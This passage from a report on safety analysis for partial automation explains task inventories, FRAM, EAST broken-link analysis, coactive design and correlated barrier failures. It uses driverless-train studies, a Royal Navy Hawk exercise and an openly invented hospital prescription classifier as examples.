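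| Output | What it produces | A released order, or a query to the doctor |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The patient's record is up to date |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The pharmacist's attention, a drug reference |
| Time | When it must happen, or how long it can take | Before the dose is due |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The hospital's dosing rules |

The analyst then links the functions. For instance, the output of the kidney test is part of the precondition for checking a dose. Next, the analyst asks how each output varies on ordinary days. It may come early or late, or be less precise than it should be. The analyst then traces what happens when several of these variations combine.

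Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory is slow on Monday mornings, when the wards send most of their orders, so a patient's record still shows Friday's kidney results. A pharmacist who knows this holds back the riskier orders until the new results arrive. Nobody has made an error, so there would be no incident report, and the pharmacist might not think the habit worth mentioning. But a classifier using the same record would clear those orders based on Friday's results.

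FRAM is good at finding contributions like this one, which matter only because of what is happening elsewhere. But it usually produces descriptions rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the combination occurs. Analysts can also link only the functions they have thought to include, and a model of a whole hospital would be too large to read.

### A combined procedure

These methods fit together fairly naturally, because each starts from something that another one leaves unexplained. One way to combine them is this:

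1. Set the boundary. State which part of the job the machine will take over, for which cases and at what times. Include the people who receive the operator's work, or else a note to a nurse won't count as a contribution.
2. Record the work as done. Draft a task analysis from the written procedures, then correct it through observation and interviews. Use FRAM where timing or other people's work seems to matter.
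3. List the contributions by type: anticipating, noticing, adapting or refusing, recovering, informing others and learning. Name the harm that each one prevents. If a type has no entries, go back and ask about it.
4. For each contribution, note the cue that prompts it, the time available, how often people need it and how well they do it. List their limits too.
5. Mark what will happen to each contribution after automation.
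6. Show the list to the operators and to the colleagues who depend on them, and ask what is missing.

The marks in step 5 need strict definitions, or a project team will tend to choose whichever mark is most comfortable. "Replaced" should mean that the machine does the same thing and somebody has tested that it does. "Moved" should mean that a named person will receive the cue and have time to act on it. "No longer needed" should mean that the hazard has gone. Any other contribution is "lost" until the team shows that another mark applies.

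### The procedure applied to the pharmacist

The invented hospital might have written the list below if it had used this procedure before its classifier began clearing prescriptions. The entries are also invented.

| Contribution or limit | Cue, and time to act | How often needed, and how well people do it | In a written procedure? | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the dose with the limit (noticing) | The dose on the order; minutes | Every order; well, except when tired | Yes | Replaced |
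| Catches slips when typing in paper orders (noticing) | Paper and screen differ; minutes | Every day; well | Yes | No longer needed, since all orders are now electronic |
| Sees that a permitted dose makes no sense for this patient (noticing) | Drug and diagnosis don't match; minutes | Most weeks; depends on experience | No | Lost for cleared orders |
| Holds the order and phones the doctor (refusing, informing) | An order that seems wrong; until the dose is due | Most days; junior staff hesitate to challenge senior doctors | Yes, but not when to do it | Lost for cleared orders |
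| Leaves a note for the nurse (informing) | A drug that is easy to give wrongly; until the nurse gives it | Most days; often forgotten on busy ones | No | Lost for cleared orders |
| Asks for a new dose when kidney results worsen (anticipating) | A new laboratory result; hours | Most weeks; only if the pharmacist thinks to look | No | Moved to the ward doctor |
| Stops a wrong drug after releasing it (recovering) | A later order contradicts the first; under an hour | Rarely; sometimes too late | No | Lost for cleared orders |
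| Spots a ward's repeated mistake (learning) | Similar errors in many orders; weeks | A few times a year; only by someone who often reads that ward's orders | No | Lost if the classifier doesn't detect the mistake |
| Limit: misses more errors late in a long shift | None; people are poor at noticing their own tiredness | Every long shift | No | Gone for cleared orders, remains for the rest |
| Limit: treats similar orders differently | None | Every day | No | Gone for cleared orders, along with any good reasons for the difference |

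The classifier fully replaces only one of the eight contributions, though it is the one pharmacists make most often and probably the one the hospital had in mind when it compared them with the machine. Five are at least partly lost, and four of those appear in no procedure. The hospital would have to weigh these losses against the gain in the first row, which might outweigh them all if tired pharmacists used to miss many excessive doses.

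The ward doctor was already receiving the kidney results before the classifier arrived, and the pharmacist was a second person who might act on them. The doctor has gained no new information or time, so the contribution listed as "moved" hasn't really moved, and the hospital has lost a barrier. The strict definition of a transfer requires both the cue and the time, but the doctor may well have had both all along. Anyone applying the definition should therefore also ask whether the receiving person was already doing the same thing.

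When a contribution is marked "lost", someone should decide whether to restore it or accept the loss. The hospital could restore the notes to nurses by having the classifier attach a standard warning to drugs that are easy to give wrongly. It could have a pharmacist read a sample of each ward's cleared orders, which would help with repeated mistakes but not with an order that needs stopping within the hour. It might reasonably accept some losses, provided somebody makes that choice knowingly.

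### An inventory made for driverless trains

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the country's Federal Railway Authority, commissioned an inventory of this kind for train drivers. *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what drivers do and how well their senses perform, as a basis for setting requirements for automatic trains. Part of the reason for the inventory is legal. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that European rules let a developer use the human driver as the safety benchmark if the new system has similar functions, and nobody can judge that without a list of the driver's functions.

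The researchers went through the driving rules of Germany's main rail network, extracted each task and recorded whether drivers need sight, hearing, balance or touch for it. They then separated normal from disrupted operation, identified the purpose of each task and grouped tasks with similar purposes. This resembles a hierarchical task analysis built from the bottom up. With the help of a 2017 study on dividing work between people and machines, they judged which groups a highly automated railway would be likely to hand over:

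| Group of tasks | Example | Can it be automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and controlling speed | Stopping at the usual place | Yes |
| Closing the doors | Watching the passenger doors | Yes |
| Monitoring the train | Keeping to the timetable's speeds | Yes |
| Monitoring the infrastructure | Watching the line for anything that could endanger the train | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Detecting fire, smoke or a derailment | Partly |
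| Coupling | Pushing vehicles together | Perhaps |
| Communicating with passengers | Explaining that the driver has overridden the emergency brake | No |
| Operational communication | Telling the signaller that the train is ready to leave | No |
| Repairs | Removing a faulty vehicle from the train | No |
| Evacuation | Getting people off the train | No |

About 69% of the tasks involve sight. The researchers report that drivers also often listen to the train to check that it is running properly, and that experienced drivers can tell from its vibrations how well the wheels are gripping the rails. A camera on the front of the train would not pick up these sounds or vibrations. The researchers agreed with the client to leave out smell, which seems an unfortunate omission because the job includes detecting fire.

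The more serious gap is that they compared the tasks in the rules with those in a railway standard and did not consider tasks that appeared in neither. Their list of tasks is therefore an inventory of work as imagined. If a driver habitually warned the next train about children playing near the line, the list would include that task only if the rules or the standard did.

The researchers acknowledge that the rules don't capture drivers' knowledge of a line or how they choose a response. German drivers must know each line they drive or follow extra rules. A driver who knows a line can anticipate trouble at a particular level crossing, but may also see what they expect to see and misread the situation. A driver who sees something near the track may brake hard, sound the horn or do nothing, and the researchers report that nothing is yet known about how drivers choose. They suggest in-depth interviews,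 and the critical decision method would suit these well.

The researchers describe operators' limits in more detail than their contributions. In darkness, visual acuity falls to about 5% of its daytime level. Tiredness narrows the field of vision. One study they cite found that people detect an unexpected object at half the distance at which they detect an expected one. Much of this evidence comes from car drivers, and the researchers defend using it by arguing that the tasks are similar.

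### Measuring how well drivers see

The researchers chose infrastructure monitoring as the group of tasks for which to fill in the "how well" column, partly because of accident reports from 2014 to 2020. Drivers had made errors in 12 of 33 train collisions, most often by failing to observe signals or passing them at danger. Using accident reports is a sensible way to find a task where failure matters, but it has the same limitation as using accident files in aviation.

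Researchers put 43 qualified train drivers in two simulators, one in Berlin and one at the German Aerospace Center, and asked them to sound the horn when they saw a coloured cube on or beside the track. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. A cube's size affected reaction times at least twice as much as its contrast with the background. For the smallest-looking cube, with high contrast and at 100 km/h, the researchers' model gives a 51% chance that the driver has still not reacted after five seconds, by which time the train has travelled about 140 metres.

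The 711 recorded reaction times cover only the cubes that drivers responded to. Tagiew and Balaji point out that neither the report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that drivers missed. This is arguably the most important figure for safety, because a developer who wants to match human performance needs a miss rate to aim at. The drivers also knew that cubes were coming, whereas on a real line they may go for months without seeing an obstacle.

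Other studies don't give one clear number either. Tagiew and Balaji collected results from several countries. In German field experiments, observers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. In Japanese accident statistics, the median detection distance for a fallen rock was 30 metres. These distances are hard to compare because the objects differ and accident statistics are bound to include many cases where the driver saw the object too late. A study of accident data from an undisclosed European region estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

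An entry like "drivers are good at spotting obstacles" is nearly useless unless it specifies the object, the lighting, the speed and the kind of study behind it. Tagiew and Balaji consider operators' own safety records the most realistic source, but railways rarely publish them.

The last step is to record what happens to each contribution. A table that Jäger (2018) reproduces from an international standard on automated railways does this for nine basic functions. On a driverless train with an attendant, the system takes over avoiding obstacles, while staff still monitor the train's condition. With nobody on board, the system also takes over monitoring, and the system, control-centre staff or both detect and manage incidents.

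Moving a capability to the control centre is harder than recording the move in a table, and a good deal of current work concerns what it would involve. Quante, Mühl and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) describe a catalogue of requirements for remote train drivers, covering people, technology and organisation. It draws on interviews with experts and on research into remote operation in rail, road and air traffic and in robotics. A remote driver might take over many of the decisions, but would not feel the vibrations that reveal poor grip unless designers found a way to transmit them. Alternatively, the system could measure the grip itself.

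### What the lists leave out

Even a careful inventory depends on people describing things they may never have had to explain. Experts sometimes justify a decision with a sensible reason that was not their real one. An analyst can check a stated reason by writing pairs of cases that differ only in the cue the expert cited. If pharmacists say they query an order because of the patient's age, but query it just as often when the analyst changes the age, something else is prompting them. The check takes little effort, and it would also show whether different pharmacists rely on different cues.

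Analysts also differ. McDermott and colleagues have analysts sort interview answers under themes such as "directing attention" and "calibrated trust", and two people might sort the same answer differently. They suggest merging the interviewers' notes into one document per expert, and discourage audio recordings because transcribing them takes so long. This saves time but makes it harder to tell how much the result depends on the analyst. For a safety inventory, it would be better if two analysts each made a list before seeing the other's.

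Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many contributions both analysts missed. If one analyst finds 20 contributions, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Together the analysts have found 26 contributions, so perhaps four are missing. If only six appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The analysts would have found 32 of them, so nearly half would be missing.

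The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that every contribution is equally easy to find. Both analysts will notice the phone calls, but both may overlook a habit that no pharmacist thinks to mention. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that a list is complete, though a small one is good evidence that it is incomplete.

The German simulator study gives some evidence of how reliable the measuring step is. Object size, contrast and speed affected reaction times in the same direction in both simulators, and by similar relative amounts. The reaction times differed, mainly because the cubes looked larger in one simulator. This suggests that simulators are better for finding what makes a driver's task harder than for setting the exact time a machine has to beat. The results don't show whether the researchers had listed the right tasks.

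Agreement can't prove a list complete, because some contributions don't exist until somebody needs them. An analyst who interviewed DC-10 crews in early 1989 would probably not have listed "steers with the engines after losing all three hydraulic systems", though Denny Fitch might have mentioned it if the analyst had interviewed him. A general entry such as "improvises when no procedure fits" would have been correct, but too vague for anyone to test whether a machine could replace that contribution. By the strict definition, it would have to stay marked as lost.

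## How do you find the information that other people and systems relied on?

The methods in the last section start with the operator, but operators don't always know what their colleagues learn from how they work. A nurse may have learned to double-check an order when one pharmacist says "that should be fine" a little slowly. The pharmacist wouldn't list this as a contribution, because they don't know the nurse relies on it.

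An information dependency is a case in which one person or system needs something that another knows, says or shows in order to act safely. Dependencies on notes and phone calls are the easiest to find because notes and calls leave a trace, while tone of voice and visible hesitation usually don't. Some of the pilots NASA interviewed listened for stress in other crews' voices, a cue that no crew would include in a list of its duties. Sometimes a person relies only on knowing that a colleague has looked at something. A nurse who believes that a pharmacist has read an order may spend less time on it, which is reasonable as long as the pharmacist has read it.

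Machines can depend on people in the same way. Suppose the invented hospital regularly retrains its classifier on pharmacists' decisions. Once pharmacists read only the doubtful prescriptions, they make no decisions about the rest, so the training data no longer includes corrections for prescriptions the classifier wrongly clears.

An analyst therefore has to question the people who receive the operator's information as well as the operator. A hospital has too many connections to keep in mind, so it also helps to work through them in a set order. FRAM links functions to one another, but two other methods deal more directly with who needs what from whom.

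### Three networks

One of these methods is Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST). Stanton and Harvey (2016), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, use it to look for risks before an accident happens. They assume that most accidents happen at least partly because information doesn't get from one person, machine or task to another. For example, when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour in 1987, the crew on the bridge had no information about whether the bow doors were closed, and the ship capsized.

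As a theory of accidents this seems too broad, since a tired person can receive all the right information and still misread it. But it makes EAST a good tool for finding information dependencies. The analyst draws three networks:

- The social network contains the agents, which can be people, organisations or machines. A link means that information passes from one to another.
- The task network contains the activities, linked where one depends on another.
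- The information network contains the separate pieces of information that people use, linked where they are related.

The analyst then joins the networks by labelling each piece of information with the agents who hold it and grouping it under the tasks that use it. The analyst can look up what information should pass between any two linked agents or tasks.

Stanton and Harvey applied this to a Royal Navy training exercise. The Navy flies Hawk jets low over the sea to imitate missiles, so a frigate's gunners and radar operators can practise against them. The Hawk has no radar altimeter to measure its height above the sea precisely, so flying it this low takes great skill. After a Hawk struck the sea in 2000, without loss of life, the Navy raised the minimum height. Some years later, pilots with less experience of such flying joined the programme. The duty holder, who is personally accountable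 for the risk to life, then raised the minimum height again.

To draw the networks, the researchers interviewed one expert twice and read official documents. The expert commented on the networks as they developed. The social network had seven agents and 19 links. One agent was the sea, which gives information to four of the others and receives none. The task network had ten tasks and 12 links, and the information network had 25 items and 50 links.

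The pilot was the most prominent agent, receiving information from all six of the others. Counting links helps an analyst decide where to start, but it's a poor guide to which links matter most. Stanton and Harvey had no recordings of people communicating, so they couldn't show how often anyone used each link. Even frequency wouldn't establish a link's importance, since a warning given once a year may matter more than a daily update.

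### Breaking one link at a time

In the "broken links" step, the analyst uses the joined map to ask what would happen if information didn't arrive. The analyst picks a link from the social or task network and looks up the information that should pass along it. For each item, they suppose that it doesn't get through, write down what could go wrong and suggest a remedy. They then restore the link and move on to the next. Stanton and Harvey don't break links in the information network, because they think information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it.

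Analysts had previously broken links only to explain past accidents, such as the 1989 Kegworth air disaster. In that accident, a broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots contributed to their shutting down the wrong engine. Other researchers have applied EAST to the 2018 Uber collision, which the next section covers.

By breaking all 19 social links and all 12 task links, Stanton and Harvey found 137 potential risks, or about four per link. The two links between the pilot and the duty holder account for 16 of them, eight in each direction. One risk is that pilots don't pass on near misses, so the duty holder can't take them into account. The suggested remedy is that pilots must report them clearly. The expert said that pilots vary in what they report because they disagree about what counts as a near miss. A link can therefore be partly broken while the people at both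 ends think it is working.

The most interesting result comes from the link between two tasks, "safe control of aircraft to simulate missile" and "Navy training". This link should carry the missile simulation as a whole and the aircraft's speed, altitude and track. If the Hawk flies higher than a real missile would, the frigate's crew practises against an unrealistic target and may be less prepared for a real attack.

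The paper's remedy is to make the altitude realistic enough for training. But the duty holder had raised the minimum height to protect the pilots, and flying lower would undo that protection. Stanton and Harvey conclude that reducing the risk to the Hawk increased the risk to the frigate. An assessment of the aircraft's safety alone would have missed the added risk to the frigate.

This is a good argument for mapping more than one part of an organisation, though nobody measured how much worse the frigate's crew became. It's also less of a discovery than it appears in the paper. The researchers' background chart of events already included possible damage to the Navy's training, so somebody knew about the problem before the researchers broke the link. The method helped by putting that problem in the same table as the pilots' safety, where a person deciding on the minimum height would be more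 likely to see it.

### Who can help whom

EAST suits work that people already do, because someone has to describe the existing links. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method, developed for robots that work with people, for systems that designers are still building. Designers who use it ask who could help whom.

They distinguish two reasons for relying on someone else. A dependency is hard if the joint work can't happen without help, as when a robot can't lift a heavy box alone. It is soft if help would make the work faster, more reliable or more robust. Their examples of soft dependencies include telling a colleague that you're running late, warning someone to watch their step and mentioning that it has started to rain. They say their observations so far suggest that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

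Many of the pharmacist's unwritten contributions are soft in this sense. For example, the nurse can give a drug without a note, usually without harm, so a designer who asked only what the job strictly requires would leave the note out.

To support either kind of dependency, the people and machines involved need three things from one another:

- Observability: others can see the relevant parts of what an agent is doing and what it knows.
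- Predictability: others can anticipate an agent's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own.
- Directability: agents can influence one another's behaviour, through anything from a command to a suggestion or warning.

The designer works out the details with an interdependence analysis table. Each row is a subtask from an ordinary task analysis, along with the knowledge, skill or other capacity it needs. The columns then set out possible arrangements of the team. In each arrangement, one agent performs the subtask and the others may support it. The designer colours every cell, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

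| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity needed, but not enough | Can supply help that the performer must have |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

When the performer and the supporter are both yellow, the performer has a weakness that the supporter could cover. If the supporter is red, nobody can cover the weakness, so the designer has to make the performer more reliable. Johnson and colleagues met this problem in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The connection had a delay of at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. Their team therefore put a lot of work into the walking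 software.

Where help is possible, the designer decides whether to provide for it and then writes down what it requires. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an older robot that could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. For a person to help with that judgement, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask for help before proceeding (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). The designer met these requirements with a handheld device that showed the person a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. This fallback would need some thought in a safety-critical job, because when the person is busy, it returns the decision to the robot that was unsure.

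### A check that a script removed

Johnson and colleagues also saw automation remove a check during the contest. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it as a script. The robot couldn't verify its own grip, and the operator had no chance to verify it either because the whole script ran without stopping. After many failures, the team changed the software to replay the script one step at a time and show the operator each action in advance.

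This made the robot observable and predictable, but if a step went wrong the team still had to abandon the script and write a new one. So they added directability by letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step. They used 50 scripts in the five hose runs of the contest, and 25 of the scripts needed no intervention. Eight scripts failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered each time.

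The table already showed that the robot couldn't verify its grip, so the team could have foreseen the problem by going back to the table before automating the grasp. Johnson and colleagues recommend re-examining the whole system after each change.

In the same runs, the operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints. The team says it would have failed three of the five runs without joint control. A designer who kept only frequently used features would have removed it.

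### The links around the pharmacist

For the invented hospital, the social network would include the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse, the laboratory, the patient and the electronic record. Before the classifier arrived, these were the main links to and from the pharmacist:

- From the doctor: the order, and the reason for it if the pharmacist asked.
- From the laboratory, through the record: the patient's kidney results.
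- To the doctor: a phone call when an order seemed wrong.
- To the nurse: a note about how to give the drug, and the knowledge that a pharmacist had read the order.
- From the nurse: questions about the notes, and news of how patients had reacted.
- To the ward: a warning when staff kept making the same mistake.

The tasks in the network are, in sequence, writing the order, checking it, releasing it, giving the drug and watching the patient. The note connects the check to giving the drug and watching the patient.

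Now break the link that carries the note. Suppose the classifier clears an order for which the pharmacist would have written: "Give over an hour. Stop if she flushes. Her kidneys are poor, so ask me before repeating the dose." Following Stanton and Harvey's procedure, the analyst considers each piece of information separately:

| What the nurse doesn't receive | What could go wrong | What could replace it |
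|---|---|---|
| How fast to give the drug | The nurse gives it at the usual speed and the patient reacts badly | A standard warning |
| Which sign of trouble to watch for | The nurse recognises the reaction late, so stops the drug late | A standard warning |
| The advice about this patient's kidneys | The nurse repeats the dose on schedule and the drug builds up | Advice from someone, or a program, that has checked her results |
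| The knowledge that a pharmacist has considered the order | The nurse can't tell how much checking it has had | A label showing who or what cleared it |

A standard warning, which earlier looked like a simple way to restore the notes, would replace only two of these four items. The advice about the kidneys is the hardest to replace because it depends on the patient. It is also the item most likely to be overlooked if a list of the pharmacist's tasks includes only "leaves a note".

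The last row also affects how nurses interpret a missing note. Before the classifier, an order without a note usually meant that a pharmacist had read it and had nothing to add, though on a busy day the pharmacist might have forgotten to write one. When the classifier clears an order, there is no note because no pharmacist has read it. In both cases the nurse sees a released order with no note, and may still assume that a pharmacist has read it.

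Losing the note also reduces what the pharmacist learns from nurses. Nurses used to phone with questions about the notes, and from those calls the pharmacist learned which drugs gave the ward trouble. With fewer notes to ask about, nurses call less, and the pharmacist may write worse notes for the orders that still arrive.

The hospital could respond by telling nurses to look up every drug themselves. That might protect the patient receiving the drug, but it would take nurses' time from everyone else on the ward. As with the Hawk and the frigate, the map shows that risk has shifted to other people only if the analyst has included them.

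The interdependence table approaches the same problem from the design side. With the classifier as performer and the pharmacist as supporter, part of it might look like this:

| Subtask | Classifier | Pharmacist | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the dose with the limit | Green | Red | Nothing more, since the pharmacist can add nothing here |
| Judge whether a permitted dose makes sense for the patient | Yellow | Yellow | A way for the pharmacist to see the order and stop it |
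| Settle a doubt with the doctor | Red | Orange | A hold on the order until the pharmacist has an answer |
| Tell the nurse how to give the drug | Orange | Orange | A way for the pharmacist to see which orders need more than a standard warning, and add to them |

The earlier inventory marked the judgement in the second row as lost for cleared orders. The pharmacist could still help with it, but cannot see or stop those orders.

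To act safely on cleared orders under the new arrangement, the nurse also needs to see what kind of check each order has had. The nurse must know when a warning will appear, because otherwise the nurse can't interpret the absence of one. When something looks wrong, the nurse must be able to hold the drug and reach a pharmacist who can open the order. Adding a warning to every order would not meet these needs. Johnson and colleagues caution that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and a nurse who sees a warning on every order will probably stop reading them.

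### What the two methods cost and how far to trust them

Neither method needs special equipment. Stanton and Harvey think that an organisation's own staff could apply theirs, although they acknowledge that practitioners often lack the time and training for such methods. The work grows quickly as agents are added to the map. Seven agents can have at most 42 one-way links, while 20 can have 380, and the analyst has to consider several pieces of information for each link that exists.

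Breaking one link at a time also misses the effects of losing several together. Stanton and Harvey recommend that future studies break several at once, but their 31 links already make 465 pairs to test. A hospital could reasonably start with links that could break from the same cause, such as all those that run through one person.

The interdependence table takes less work if the designer covers only a small part of the job, as Johnson and colleagues did when they described the hose task. But the designer has to finish a task analysis first, and anything that analysis left out will also be missing from the table. The designer also has to colour each cell again for every arrangement of the team, and revise the colours as the design changes.

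Both methods depend heavily on judgement. Stanton and Harvey list eight items of information that the pilot and the duty holder share on the joined map. They then break eight items in the direction from pilot to duty holder, but only four of these are on that list. The other four are near misses, experience, skill and culture, which are sensible additions, but another analyst might have added different ones. The colours are just as open to dispute, particularly whether a performer is green or yellow. A developer may call a classifier green after a good test result, while a pharmacist who remembers its mistakes calls it yellow. As with the inventory, they could each fill in the table separately and then compare.

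There is little evidence that either method works. Stanton and Harvey claim only "some face validity", because their expert's remark about uneven reporting matched one of the predicted failures, but the same expert had supplied the account on which the networks were based. Nobody checked which of the 137 risks later caused trouble, or whether any trouble came from a risk outside that list. Stanton and Harvey also accept that an analyst can never know whether the networks are complete.

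Coactive design has a more impressive record, because Johnson and colleagues' team won the contest against 25 other teams, scoring 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39. But we can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to good engineers. The paper says that a creative designer could have developed the same features without the method. The contest also measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether designers had found everything that people relied on.

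An organisation about to automate a job can use both methods. EAST is more useful while people still do the work, because the analyst can ask them what information they receive and from whom. Once the developers have a design, an interdependence table can show which of those links the design supports and what it would take to restore the others.

### Adding time

Both methods produce static maps, which show only whether a link exists. If a note arrives after the nurse has given the drug, it is useless, but the map would still show the link as intact.

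*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) offers a way to include timing. It criticises coactive design for not modelling the work of coordination and for being hard to scale to many people and machines. Its model is a network of functions and resources, in which each function uses some resources and produces others. For example, a robot's camera function uses the camera angle and the robot's position to produce an image. Awareness is also a resource, so if an operator needs to know what the robot is doing, the model includes both that knowledge and the monitoring that keeps it up to date. In the pharmacist example, the nurse's knowledge that someone has read the order would be a resource, and some function would have to produce it.

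The designer can then set a maximum age for the information each function uses. In a simulation, when a function is about to use information older than its limit, the program first runs the function that updates it. If that function also needs newer information, the program goes back another step, and so on. The designer can vary the limits to see how the order and amount of work change.

On Monday mornings at the invented hospital, for example, a patient's record still shows Friday's kidney results. If the dose check accepts three-day-old results, the order goes through immediately. If it requires same-day results, the order waits for the laboratory and the patient may get the drug late. The pharmacist used to make this trade-off by habit, holding back only the riskier orders. A designer who replaces the pharmacist has to set an explicit limit on how old the results can be, and probably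 needs a different limit for each type of drug.

IJtsma and Hargis also use the network to compare ways of dividing work between a ground robot at a disaster site and its remote operator. They calculate modularity, which is higher when closely connected functions belong to the same agent, and take low modularity to mean that the robot and operator will need to coordinate more. Three functions could go to either agent: planning the path, locating obstacles and working out the robot's position. Modularity was highest (0.082) when the operator located obstacles and worked out the robot's position, whether or not the operator also planned the path. It was lowest (−0.163) when the operator only planned the path.

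If that is right, leaving a person one piece of a closely connected job can demand more coordination than leaving them several. This is a reason to be wary, for example, of having the pharmacist phone doctors about orders that a machine has read. But the scores describe the structure of a model and don't measure anyone's workload, and IJtsma and Hargis say that their framework isn't meant for verification or validation.

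A map also goes out of date as the machines on it change. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made a similar point about people and robots in August 2026. A robot's abilities can vary a lot with context, and the people working with it differ in expertise and priorities, so a team can't assess once what each member can do and assume it stays true. The same goes for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An update can turn a green cell yellow, or the reverse, without any visible change in the agent's role.

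EAST already counts machines as agents, so an analyst can add AI agents to a map without changing the method. But AI agents make it more important to break several links together. Suppose the invented hospital introduced an agent that summarised each patient's record for the doctor, the nurse and the classifier. If the summary left out a kidney result, all three would miss it. An analyst who broke one link at a time would assume that the other two still had the result and could catch the error.

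## Why can partial automation reduce safety without anyone noticing?

At the invented hospital, the number of harmful errors reaching patients can rise after the classifier is introduced, even though every prescription still gets two checks and the classifier misses fewer errors than the pharmacist did. The hospital's usual figures would barely show this increase.

### Two barriers that miss the same errors

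Suppose doctors at the invented hospital write 1,000 prescriptions with harmful errors. Of these, 900 are ordinary, such as a dose over the limit, and 100 are unusual, such as a permitted dose that is wrong for the patient. The pharmacist misses 10% of each kind. The nurse misses 25% of the ordinary errors and 75% of the unusual ones. The classifier misses 2% of the ordinary errors but 62% of the unusual ones, perhaps because its training data contained few like them.

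| | Ordinary errors (900) | Unusual errors (100) | All errors (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist misses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nurse then misses | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Classifier misses | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Nurse then misses | 4.5 | 46.5 | 51 |

The classifier misses a fifth fewer errors than the pharmacist, yet the number reaching patients rises from 30 to 51. This happens because the pharmacist caught both kinds of error equally well, while the classifier does worst on the kind that the nurse is also bad at catching.

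Someone who knew only the average miss rates, 8% for the classifier and 30% for the nurse, might multiply them and expect 24 errors to reach patients. That calculation assumes that the two barriers miss errors independently. The general formula has a second term:

P(both miss) = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h)

Here m and h are the two barriers' miss rates on cases of a given difficulty, and E is the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the barriers tend to do badly on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. To calculate it, take each barrier's difference from its own average, multiply the two differences, and weight the result by the share of cases:

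0.9 × (0.02 − 0.08) × (0.25 − 0.30) + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.08) × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.027

Adding the covariance of 0.027 to 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 gives 0.051, or 51 errors in 1,000. More than half of the errors that reach patients come from the covariance, which simple multiplication leaves out. For the pharmacist and the nurse, the covariance is zero because the pharmacist's miss rate is the same for both kinds of error.

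The formula comes from research on software. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that, contrary to engineers' hopes, versions of a program written by separate teams to cover for one another don't fail independently if some inputs are harder than others for every team. In their version of the formula the second term is a variance, which can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence would predict. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, which replaced the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi applied the model to a specialist reading breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious features.

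Two of the assumptions behind the figure of 51 favor the classifier. First, the hospital assumes that the pharmacist corrects every error in the orders the classifier sends on. If the pharmacist missed 10% of those errors, as before, about 25 more would get past the nurse, for a total of 76. The true number would probably be lower, since a pharmacist who knows that the classifier has flagged an order is likely to check it more carefully. Second, the figure assumes that the nurse checks as well as before. But the pharmacist no longer writes notes on cleared orders, and if that raises the nurse's miss rate on unusual errors from 75% to 90%, about 60 errors get through instead of 51.

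### What the hospital's figures leave out

In an ordinary accuracy test, the hospital would choose the classifier because it had 80 misses instead of 100. To see the problem, the hospital would have to sort those errors by kind and sort the nurse's errors the same way, even though nobody plans to replace the nurse.

The error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues note that trials of breast-screening software use a much higher proportion of cancers than the less than 1% found in the screened population, because otherwise the trials would take too long. In their illustrative example, 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult to detect, against 10% in real use. The reader and software together miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in use, although neither has changed. The error rate can also be higher in use than in a trial. If a new specialist ward raised the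 share of unusual errors at the invented hospital from 10% to 20%, 97 errors per 1,000 would reach patients with the classifier, against 35 with the pharmacist.

The hospital's routine counts would be even more misleading, because they include only the errors that somebody catches. The first check used to catch 900 errors and now catches 920, while the nurse used to catch 70 and now catches 29. The nurse's count fell partly because the classifier leaves fewer errors to find, but also because the nurse lets more through. A manager could easily attribute the whole drop to the classifier stopping errors earlier.

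Harm to patients is the better measure, but like accident records in aviation, it takes a long time to show a difference. Suppose the 1,000 errors are one year's total, and staff recognise and report one in 20 of those that reach patients. Expected reports would rise from 1.5 a year to about 2.6. If reports arrive at random, the hospital has a slightly better than even chance of recording two or fewer in the first year, a number that would have seemed normal before the classifier arrived.

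### The person left to watch

In other kinds of partial automation, a person watches a machine do the task. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this often works badly. It mainly covers process plants, such as chemical works, where automatic controls ran the plant in normal conditions and operators took over when something went wrong.

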